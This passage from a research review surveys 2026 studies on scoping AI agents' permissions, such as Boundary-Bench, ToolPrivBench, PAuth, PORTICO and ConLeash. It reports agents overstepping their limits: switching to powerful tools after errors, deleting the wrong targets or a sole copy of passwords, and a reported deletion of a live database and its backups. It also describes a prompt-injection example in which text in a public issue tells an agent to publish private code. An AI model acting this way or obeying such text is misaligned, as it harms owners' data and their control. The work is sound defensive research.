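The scores measure precision but not recall, so a missing permission shows up only if the task then fails. The higher completion rate suggests that the gain in precision did not come from cutting needed permissions. In every row, the model was more accurate about tools than about files. Similarly, a hospital can predict that a nurse will open patient records without knowing which patients' records they will be.

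Written procedures can also call for too many permissions. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 public skills and found that 6,590, about 10%, did things beyond what a user's request allowed or required. One skill tracked periods of focused work. If a user asked for a chart of the past week, it also sent the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and command history. A model that learned from this skill which permissions to grant would learn to allow all of this.

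Whether an action is excessive also depends on the request. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a skill analyses a code repository, collects information about the computer and sends a report to a server. These actions are fine if the user asked for all three, but excessive if the user wanted only a local summary of recent changes. Their software checks whether the request authorises an action, then removes the action and reruns the task to see whether the user still gets what they asked for. An action must be both authorised and necessary, because a task can need something that the user never agreed to.

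Mistakes can also spread when agents pass work on. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes that a separate model turn the user's request into one rule for each tool. In one version of the system, agents further along the chain can narrow those rules but never widen them. This stops a subagent from gaining more access than the user gave the first agent, but it also means no later agent can repair an omission in the original rules.

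### Turning the request into exact operations

Even a perfect choice from the usual permissions can leave an agent with too much freedom. An OAuth permission can let an agent make bank transfers, but it can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which treats the user's request as the list of permissions. Each online service uses a language model to translate the request into the exact operations the service should expect.

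Suppose a user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account." Chase translates this into a rule like

Chase.transfer(from user, to Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)

Chase does not know the balance when it writes the rule. When the agent later asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns it with a digital signature, so Chase can check that the agent did not invent the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to send the $100 to anyone else, Chase asks the user.

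This partly solves the problem of writing permissions before the facts are known. The rule can include a value that nobody knows yet, as long as the request determines how to work it out. "Pay whichever bill looks most urgent" doesn't meet that condition, because it doesn't imply any particular payment. PAuth blocks any operation that the request doesn't imply until the user approves it, so users who word requests vaguely will still get approval prompts. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent state its interpretation for the user to confirm before it starts.

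In their tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper operations, such as payments with a changed amount or recipient. (Their test set is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the one by Yan and colleagues.) With no failures in 100 tasks, the true failure rate for similar tasks could still be as high as about 3%. A bigger limitation is that they assumed clear requests. The result is good evidence that models can translate precise instructions, but little evidence of how often people give them. A normal request such as "Fix the bug described in issue 12" does not specify which files the agent should change.

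### Measuring what a defence would allow

Security tests usually record whether an attack succeeded and whether the agent finished its task. A defence can do well on both while allowing dangerous operations that the agent happened not to try. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the PAuth team built to measure this. The tool pauses a task at successive steps, presents the defence with various operations, and records which ones the defence would allow.

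In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's letter, find the monthly rent payment and change the amount. Ajar also offers operations that the task doesn't need, each weighted by the harm it could do. In a sample of six, three have a weight of 1: reading the wrong file, reading without naming a file and checking the account balance. Two faulty changes to scheduled payments have a weight of 3 each, and sending money to an attacker has a weight of 27.

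The main score, over-privilege leakage, is the total weight of the unneeded operations that the defence allows, divided by the total weight of all the unneeded operations available. The six unneeded operations here have a total weight of 36. A defence that allowed only the three harmless ones would score 3/36, or about 8%, even though it allowed half of the six. A defence that allowed only the payment to the attacker would score 27/36, or 75%. The second score, sufficiency, is a form of recall that measures the share of needed operations the defence allows.

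Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Claude Code's auto mode, on 97 tasks. Leakage under two of them differed by less than one percentage point, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks under the slightly tighter one, so a tight scope does not have to make an agent less useful. The scores also changed when a different model made the decisions, and even when the researchers asked the same questions again. A company that tests such a system once may therefore get a somewhat different scope the next day.

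Ajar bases its labels largely on one reference solution for each task. An agent might sensibly check the account balance before changing the rent, but Ajar labels that check unnecessary. The low weight limits the effect on the score, although a defence that refused the check could still interrupt a reasonable agent.

### Comparing models with people

The closest comparison between a person's lists and a model's comes from the check on Noyan's labels. One researcher wrote permission lists for 60 of the 600 requests without seeing the model's answers. To compare the two, Noyan used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

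κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most tasks need few of the 15 permissions, so two people who refused nearly everything would agree most of the time. The researcher and the model agreed on 97.1% of 688 decisions, which gave a kappa of 0.917. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of the decisions.

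The same researcher then reviewed the 20 disagreements with the model's reasons in view. Ten were the researcher's own mistakes, eight were the model's, and two were unclear. Correcting the human labels raised kappa to 0.967. This figure measures the model's agreement with one person's revised labels, not agreement among several human experts.

By this count, the researcher's lists had mistakes in up to 10 of the 60 requests and the model's in up to 8. The difference is too small to show that either was better. The review would also have missed any mistake they both made, and the researcher may have found the model's explanations persuasive. Both read the same company policy, which describes each department's usual work, so they could agree closely without either foreseeing what an agent would need in practice.

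A larger experiment, by a researcher outside the AuthBench team, compared people with a model on decisions made during a task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by buying access to an airport lounge or reading private messages.

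People who approved or refused each action allowed the seven unrequested ones 40.3% of the time. A model that reviewed the same actions flagged all seven for a human decision, along with three of the 11 required ones. The model did much better at spotting unrequested actions, but there were only seven. The people may also have been judging whether an action was helpful rather than whether anyone had asked for it. Of the 34 who judged every action, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

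Another 35 participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. That was reasonable for the first three categories, since each included both required and unrequested actions, and a fixed "allow" or "never" would have been wrong for some of them. But when the assistant asked, this group approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, their rules and later decisions blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for the people who judged every action and 54% for a third group, who judged only the actions the model had flagged.

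Neither experiment settles whether people or models write better lists, and the phone study by Groschupp and colleagues compared single decisions rather than lists. No published study seems to have compared people's and models' permission lists for the same unfamiliar tasks by running the tasks under each list. AuthBench, by Yan and colleagues, would suit such a study because its programs can already check whether a task succeeds under a given list. Researchers could give developers the same 120 instructions and view of the files that models get. They could also ask some developers to correct a model's list, to find out whether they notice missing permissions as readily as unnecessary ones.

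## What capable agents do when the scope is wrong

A mistake in a permission list doesn't determine how a task turns out. An agent may find a way to do the task without a missing permission, or may never use an extra one. In several studies from 2026, researchers gave agents scopes that were too narrow or too wide and recorded what the agents did.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

*Permission Denied* introduces Boundary-Bench, which runs coding agents on 89 existing command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent has full administrator rights and can reach any website and write to any file. The middle level removes only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limits the agent to 205 approved internet domains and lets it write only in its working folder and a few others. The researchers based these limits on common company settings and did not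 adjust them to suit the tasks. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so an agent learned of one only when an operation failed.

They tested 12 agents, each consisting of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. Every agent tried every task three times at each level. At the strictest level, the success rates of all 12 fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, but its success rate fell by 18 points.

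Seven of the tasks had no permitted solution. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights caused most of that drop, since success was already down to 66.9% at the middle level, before the later restrictions applied.

The agents rarely gave up. On the same 82 tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that reached the time limit rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and the share that finished with a wrong answer rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The owner may therefore see a slow run or a wrong result instead of an obvious error, and may not suspect the permissions.

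The owner may even see a correct result that the agent had no basis for. One of the seven impossible tasks was to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset that the agents could not download. In 13 runs, the agent submitted the right total anyway, perhaps because it had memorised the answer in training.

### What the 89 tasks show about needed sets

The researchers ran each task's official solution under the strictest level to find out which tasks were still possible. The official solutions worked unchanged for 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote a new solution that stayed within the limits. The remaining seven had no permitted solution.

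If the needed permissions are defined as those the official solution used, 39 of the 89 tasks (44%) had an under-grant. Under the fairer test described earlier, which counts an under-grant only when the scope allows no adequate plan, seven did (8%). Many official solutions used administrator rights to install software for the whole computer when a copy in the working folder would have been enough, and a few installed software that made no difference to the result. A permission list derived from these solutions would therefore have included permissions the tasks didn't need.

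In six of the seven impossible tasks, the instructions required the agent to put something in a protected folder. Anyone who compared the instructions with the scope could have spotted the conflict before the run.

A scope can leave a task solvable but make it harder and more expensive. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times its unrestricted level. The same scope had much less effect on the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, where the success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% and the average cost rose by 14%. By the fairer test, neither group contains an under-grant, so that test does not capture the difference between them.

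The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, both with and without the strictest limits, to see where the money went. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, but the median cost roughly tripled on both. The agent spent almost all of the extra money building substitutes for things it could no longer get, for instance by compiling a tool from its source code.

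An agent that works around a restriction can also leave the result somewhere unexpected. One task was to build the database program SQLite. Under the strictest level, the agents built it in their working folder, but the automatic checker looked for it only in the usual place and failed every run. When the researchers widened the check, 80.6% of the runs passed, compared with 97.2% without restrictions. A user who looked only in the usual place could easily conclude that the agent had done nothing.

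These results suggest that running a known solution under a draft scope is an easy way to test it before giving the task to an agent. In Boundary-Bench, 83.5% of the extra failures on possible tasks were on the 32 tasks whose official solution had stopped working. But an unfamiliar task has no known solution to run. Telling the agents about the limits might also have prevented some of the failed attempts, but the researchers did not test that.

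### When a more powerful tool is available

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents use more power than a job needs. It has 544 invented scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the job. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel department's normal process, while the powerful ones skip its checks or can change records across the whole company. The agent is allowed to use all six tools, so each scenario deliberately gives it more power than it needs.

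The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

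Failures of ordinary tools made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a powerful one. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

General safety training did little to change this. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, the models became much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour. But one model's use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model which tool to use for a harmless one, such as changing an employee's manager. Training on tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

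### Instructions and labels

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They first tested how much tool failures matter, using only three small models. When every tool worked at the first attempt, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6%. With temporary errors, the main score was 57% for Qwen3-8B and 63% for Qwen3-30B. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no difference.

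They then tried two remedies, both of which the model was free to ignore. They told it to use the least powerful tool that would do the job and, after an error, to retry at the same level first. They also labeled each tool with its type (read, write or administer) and a cost score from 1 to 10.

Labels lowered the main score on seven of the eight models, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score began at 1.5%, showed no clear change. With labels and the instruction together, the score was below 7% on every model except Qwen3-8B, where it was 16%.

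The main score makes the labels look better than they are, though, because it leaves out any use of a powerful tool after an agent has tried all three ordinary ones. Every ordinary tool in this test worked on the second attempt, so no agent ever needed a powerful one. The next table counts any use of a powerful tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 67% | 72% | 63% |
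| Qwen3-30B | 88% | 86% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 73% | 54% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 77% | 69% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 71% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 4% | 8% | 2% |

On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool without any help, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

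A low rate doesn't always indicate good judgement. Llama often called tools that didn't exist after an error, and it completed 45% of scenarios with labels, down from 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 20% without help because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but the owner still has to deal with the task. The instruction, which advised retrying, raised its completion rate to 32%.

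The labels worked because they gave information about privilege. When Parkinson and colleagues labelled tools with their typical response times instead, no model's score fell significantly, and DeepSeek's rose by 12 points. In a smaller test on the two small Qwen models, replacing 30% of the label values with random numbers preserved most of the benefit. Privilege labels matter for unfamiliar work because whoever labels a tool has to understand only that tool and doesn't have to foresee any task.

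### Unclear requests

People's requests are often unclear, unlike those in ToolPrivBench. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of a request for each of 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of a project. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake would do. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, mostly with smaller models, and let the agents act without asking for approval.

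The agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs, depending on the combination. They changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

Agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of their actions were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" when several things were old, only 8.6% met that standard. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

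These agents had permission to change the wrong targets as well as the right one. A developer who knows which branch is out of date could have prevented the mistake by granting permission for that branch alone. But a developer who writes "delete the old branch" without checking the branches can't write that permission. The agent should then ask, and whether it does depends on the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, but in only 11% in OpenCode, another harness.

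Such mistakes also happen outside tests. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent that was reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups.

### Doing more than the user asked

Agents also do more than they were asked when the request is simple and harmless. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials on 500 such requests. In one request, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four coding tools in the study deleted the passwords.

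The harness mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios when it ran in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Asking first doesn't seem to have kept agents from finishing their work. Averaged over the models, OpenHands completed 75% of tasks and Claude Code 70%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The exact overstepping rates are also uncertain, because a human check of 50 runs suggested that about a quarter of the flagged oversteps were false alarms, mostly in one type of scenario.

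Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent in words what it may do. On 76 scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request stated its limits, but did so 17.1% of the time when it didn't. In a broader set of scenarios that also varied other features, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. A written limit probably helps, but how much is very uncertain from these two results.

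### Do abler agents make narrow scopes cheaper?

One could argue that narrow scopes will matter less as models improve, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a permitted route. The writer of a scope could then leave out more permissions. Boundary-Bench is the best available test of this argument. The table shows each agent's success on the 82 possible tasks, with agents ordered by how well they did without limits.

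| Model | Without limits | Strictest limits | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 79.3% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 79.3% | −2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.6% | 73.6% | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2% | 67.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8% | 70.7% | −6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.2% | 60.2% | −13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8% | 68.7% | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 58.9% | −13.5 |
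| Kimi K3 | 71.1% | 58.9% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | 57.3% | −12.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.9% | 48.0% | −10.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 55.7% | 43.9% | −11.8 |

The top five agents lost about 5 points on average, and the other seven lost about 11. Luck alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since an agent that scored unusually well without limits by chance would be likely to lose more points once limits were added. The three GPT-5.6 models offer the cleanest comparison because they share a harness. Among them, the stronger the model, the fewer points it lost.

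There are exceptions. Opus 4.8 lost less than Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 lost more than any other model despite an average score. The harness also affects the loss, and its effect is hard to separate from the model's. Over all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in its own harness but 13.9 in OpenAI's.

Even a capable agent can't complete a task that has no permitted solution, and continuing to try gets expensive. Grok's average cost for one round of the seven impossible tasks rose from $1.28 without limits to $47.85 under the strictest limits. That rise made up about 60% of Grok's total increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost for the same tasks rose much less, from $3.94 to $7.21. An owner who had compared the instructions with the scope could have avoided most of Grok's extra cost.

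### Do abler agents make old over-grants worse?

The unused cloud permissions described earlier support the opposing argument. An employee whose old role still opens a customer database may never discover this or have any reason to look. An agent that can explore a system quickly might find the database and decide that it would help. The persistence that leads an agent to a permitted route in Boundary-Bench could also lead it to a forgotten permission.

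On the whole, tests of tool choice don't show stronger models using powerful tools more often. In ToolPrivBench, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them far less than the small Qwen models did. Within the Qwen family, use didn't rise or fall steadily with size. The 30-billion-parameter model used powerful tools more than both the 8-billion and 397-billion models. It used them more than the 8-billion model partly because it nearly always kept going until the job was done.

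Other studies also give mixed results. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing a skill for a request and, separately, on choosing the tools to carry out an assigned skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on both tests. GPT-5.4 chose an overly powerful skill more often than its mini version did, with failure rates of 53% and 46%. It also failed more often on the tool test, at 67% against 59%, but that score counts empty and unreadable answers as failures. GPT-5.4 picked excessive tools less often than the mini version, in 44% of cases against 59%.

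Convenience had a much larger effect than model size. When a broader tool needed fewer details from the agent than a narrow one, every model in *FORTIS* failed in at least 75% of cases.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether eight models kept to stated limits under pressure to reach a goal. They did so in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and the most capable models were spread widely across that range. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and kept to the limits more often, by 35.6 percentage points. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Letting the models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

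Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably make agents more or less inclined to overstep. But the argument about old over-grants mainly concerns what an agent can do with a surplus permission, and most of these tests don't measure that. In ToolPrivBench, every powerful tool works with a single call, so a weak model can use it as easily as a strong one. A forgotten permission in a real company might be useful only to an agent that can work out what it gives access to and combine it with other permissions, so a weak agent that holds it is fairly safe.

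More capable agents also get more work. Suppose a weak agent oversteps in 4% of its tasks and a strong one in 2%. If a company gives the weak agent 1,000 tasks a year and the strong one 5,000, the weak agent will overstep 40 times and the strong one 100 times. The company will probably also trust the strong agent with more important systems.

Researchers could test the argument directly by giving weaker and stronger agents the same tasks and the same surplus permissions, some easy to use and others useful only after several steps. If stronger agents used more of the permissions that take several steps, surplus permissions granted in the past would be getting more dangerous as agents improve, even if stronger agents used the easy ones less often.

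The two arguments are compatible, and both are reasons to write shorter lists. In the earlier example with a 2% threshold for including a permission, a blocked task was 50 times as bad for the writer as an over-grant. If better agents make a missing permission half as bad and a surplus one twice as bad, the ratio falls to 12.5 and the threshold rises to about 7%.

### Longer tasks

Better agents also take on longer tasks. More steps usually mean more permissions for the writer to list and, as in the earlier calculation, more chances to forget one.

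The number of steps in a task overstates how hard it is to list the permissions, because many steps reuse the same one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions. Only two of them, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace, and those were the two that mattered. Someone writing the list who concentrated on permissions to change things or contact people would have had far fewer than 98 decisions to make.

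The writer also can't tell in advance how long a run will be. Repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Retrying the same operation needs no new permission, but trying a different approach often does, and the writer would have had to foresee the failure to list that permission.

Failures also make agents more likely to turn to powerful tools, so missing and surplus permissions could make each other worse. When a missing permission causes a refusal, the agent looks for another way, and a surplus permission may provide one. As an illustration, if an agent had a 2% chance of using a surplus permission after each failure, it would have about a 10% chance of using one in a run with 5 failures and about a 33% chance in a run with 20. ToolPrivBench used temporary faults and ended its runs after five turns, so it didn't test how agents respond to repeated refusals in a long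 task.

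## Boundaries designed to be revised

An owner who expects the first permission list to be wrong can decide in advance how it may change. The agent starts with a few permissions, asks for more when it needs them, and loses the extra ones afterwards. Norwegian hospitals do part of this by letting staff open records outside the normal rules.

Guidance from an international AI safety meeting held in Singapore in May 2026 recommends this approach. It says an agent should hold only the permissions its current task requires, and their scope should change as the task develops. Any increase should need explicit authorisation, rather than coming automatically from broad permissions granted at deployment. Developers should tie permissions to the task, not to the agent's identity, and decide which actions are never allowed. The guidance gives no method for working out what a task requires. Several designs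 from 2026 are meant to make that question less important.

### Charging for extra permissions

Parkinson and colleagues call their proposal "elastic least privilege". The agent always holds a small set of permissions, called its baseline. The owner also sets an envelope, which limits the extra permissions the agent may ask for as it works. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which rules out certain operations and combinations of permissions even if the owner would allow them.

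In the worked example, a developer maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read issues in the two public repositories. The envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 and opening pull requests. The ceiling forbids deletion and administrative changes. It also forbids combining untrusted text, private data, and a way to change things or send data out, as happened in the attack on private repositories described earlier.

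Each permission beyond the baseline costs the agent something for every minute it holds it. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the rule is

cost per minute = s × (total weight of the extra permissions)

As before, a read has weight 1 and a write has weight 3. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. With one of the three dangerous properties present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses the third.

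Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in the developer's public repository. Anyone can write a public issue, so the agent's baseline already includes untrusted text. Reading the code therefore uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds the second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

In the example, the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which costs 9 units. It then asks for write access, and the surcharge for a second request so soon after the first raises the cost to about 14 units per minute. The agent gives both permissions back after another six minutes, so the whole job costs about 93 units. Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

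The agent's extra read permissions also expire after at most 60 minutes, and its extra write permissions after at most 20, after which it has to ask again. It loses all its extra permissions if its budget runs out. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 per minute.

That budget of 600 units would not have prevented the plan that used more units. At 12 units used and 5 restored per minute, 20 minutes of that plan would have used a net 140 units. The saving therefore depends on the agent considering how many units each plan uses. The earlier experiment with cost labels gives some reason to doubt that it will, since with most models labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool.

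The ceiling doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In a second example, an instruction hidden in a public issue tells the agent to collect the developer's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute, and the surcharge grows until a ninth request would exceed its budget. By then the agent has read private code, and the budget alone would not stop it from publishing that code. The ceiling does, because it blocks the agent from opening a pull request in the public repository. The block remains after the agent loses access to the private code, because the agent may still have the text in its working memory.

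This proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the rule and ran only a short simulation, with no real agent. The ceiling would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception.

The baseline can change too. If the agent keeps requesting the same permission in different tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. It also suggests removing permissions that go unused. The owner doesn't have to get the baseline right at first, but does have to review these suggestions. Many small additions could still make the baseline too broad.

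### Withdrawing a permission when its subtask ends

PORTICO, a system for coding agents, withdraws a permission when the subtask that justified it ends, whereas a time limit on a permission can expire in the middle of a job or long after it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and pass it on to a second. A contract written before the task lets the agent edit the first file and run its tests, and lists the second file as one the agent may ask for.

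PORTICO gives the agent access to the second file when the agent asks for it, and removes that access when the tests pass. The agent can't trigger or delay the removal by claiming that it has or hasn't finished, because PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself ran. If the agent asks for the project's packaging notes, PORTICO refuses, because the contract doesn't list them as something the agent may access.

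Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO blocked it all ten times and the other version allowed it every time. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write to a file after the subtask had ended, while the other version blocked none. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works.

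A larger test measured what the agent loses by starting with a short list. It ran each of 37 coding tasks five times with the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Many of the tasks needed files beyond the starting scope.

| System | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed tools and paths | 97% | 92% |
| PORTICO, with requests for more access | 87% | 100% |
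| PORTICO, starting permissions only | 21% | 100% |

Letting the agent ask for more permissions raised task completion from 21% to 87%. But it could ask only for permissions the contract's author had already listed, so someone still had to foresee most of what these tasks might need. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write or whether different authors would have written similar ones.

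Withdrawing permissions can keep an agent from finishing its task. In 42 further runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for it again.

*CreepScope* (2026) includes an even stricter arrangement, in which each permission lasts for a single step. This arrangement relies on an answer key that specifies what every step needs, so the paper treats it as a best case rather than a usable system.

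### Offering choices instead of yes or no

Users of coding agents approve most of the permission prompts they see, so another approach is to change the choices a prompt offers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which lets users choose among several permissions of different breadth.

Suppose an agent answering a customer's question tries to search for prices. The user can let it search one file or the whole sales folder. If the user picks the folder, ConLeash allows later searches there without prompting the user, but prompts them again if the agent tries to search their home folder. An ordinary "Always Allow" for the search tool would have allowed the home folder search too.

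ConLeash decides whether a new action falls within an earlier approval by comparing where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does to it. Users can also write prohibitions in their own words, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to other people. A language model turns these into fixed rules that later approvals can't override.

ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of 3,538 steps in a set of mostly artificial examples. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers, in which 291 actions went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. Li and colleagues point out that this comparison favours ConLeash, because auto mode looks for actions that are risky in themselves and keeps no record of what the user has approved. Catching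 the 278 actions would have interrupted users between five and six times per session on average, and the researchers don't report how many false alarms would have added to that.

In a test of ConLeash with 16 people, participants chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited "Always Allow" in an ordinary interface. This doesn't necessarily mean they thought harder about their choices. Thirteen of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and some may have picked the lasting options in ConLeash for the same reason, though they still gave away less.

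The participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. In the artificial examples, ConLeash also missed violations of rules like never inviting outsiders to a meeting, because its rule language couldn't distinguish a company's own email addresses from other people's. Enforcing 45 of the 48 prohibitions is good evidence that software can turn ordinary sentences into working limits, but not that people think of the right limits, since each task in the study gave them something specific to protect.

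### Training agents to use less

Developers can also leave the scope unchanged and train the agent to use less of it. Tu and Tu did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters (*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, 2026). Their software rated every action on six kinds of authority, including changing data, reading secrets and making changes that last beyond the task. Each of the 1,500 training tasks came with a level of authority sufficient to complete it. The model earned reward for finishing the task and lost some for exceeding that level.

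On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, while the share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the increase came from the model finishing more tasks, because excess authority was already uncommon.

The training carried over poorly to an outside test. On ToolPrivBench, the trained model used a powerful tool unnecessarily in 45.0% of scenarios, and the original model did so in 45.2%. Telling both models to use the least privilege necessary lowered the rates to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the original. The researchers then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them based on the kinds of situation in ToolPrivBench. Its rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it.

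These figures are also for the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, the chosen model succeeded without excess authority 97.6% of the time, while the other two did so about 86% of the time. Tu and Tu recommend using such training to supplement enforced limits, not replace them. For unfamiliar work, the ToolPrivBench result is the main reason to agree, because an agent's next task may differ from its training as much as that benchmark did.

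### Is an outer limit easier to foresee?

Each of these designs still requires somebody to make some decisions before the work begins.

| Design | Decided beforehand | Decided during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic least privilege | Baseline, outer limit, forbidden combinations and costs | Which extra permissions to use, and when |
| PORTICO | Starting permissions, everything the agent may ask for, and what ends each permission | Whether and when to ask |
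| ConLeash | Prohibitions, which the user can also add later | How broad each permission should be |
| Training | Enough authority for each training task | How much of its scope the agent uses |

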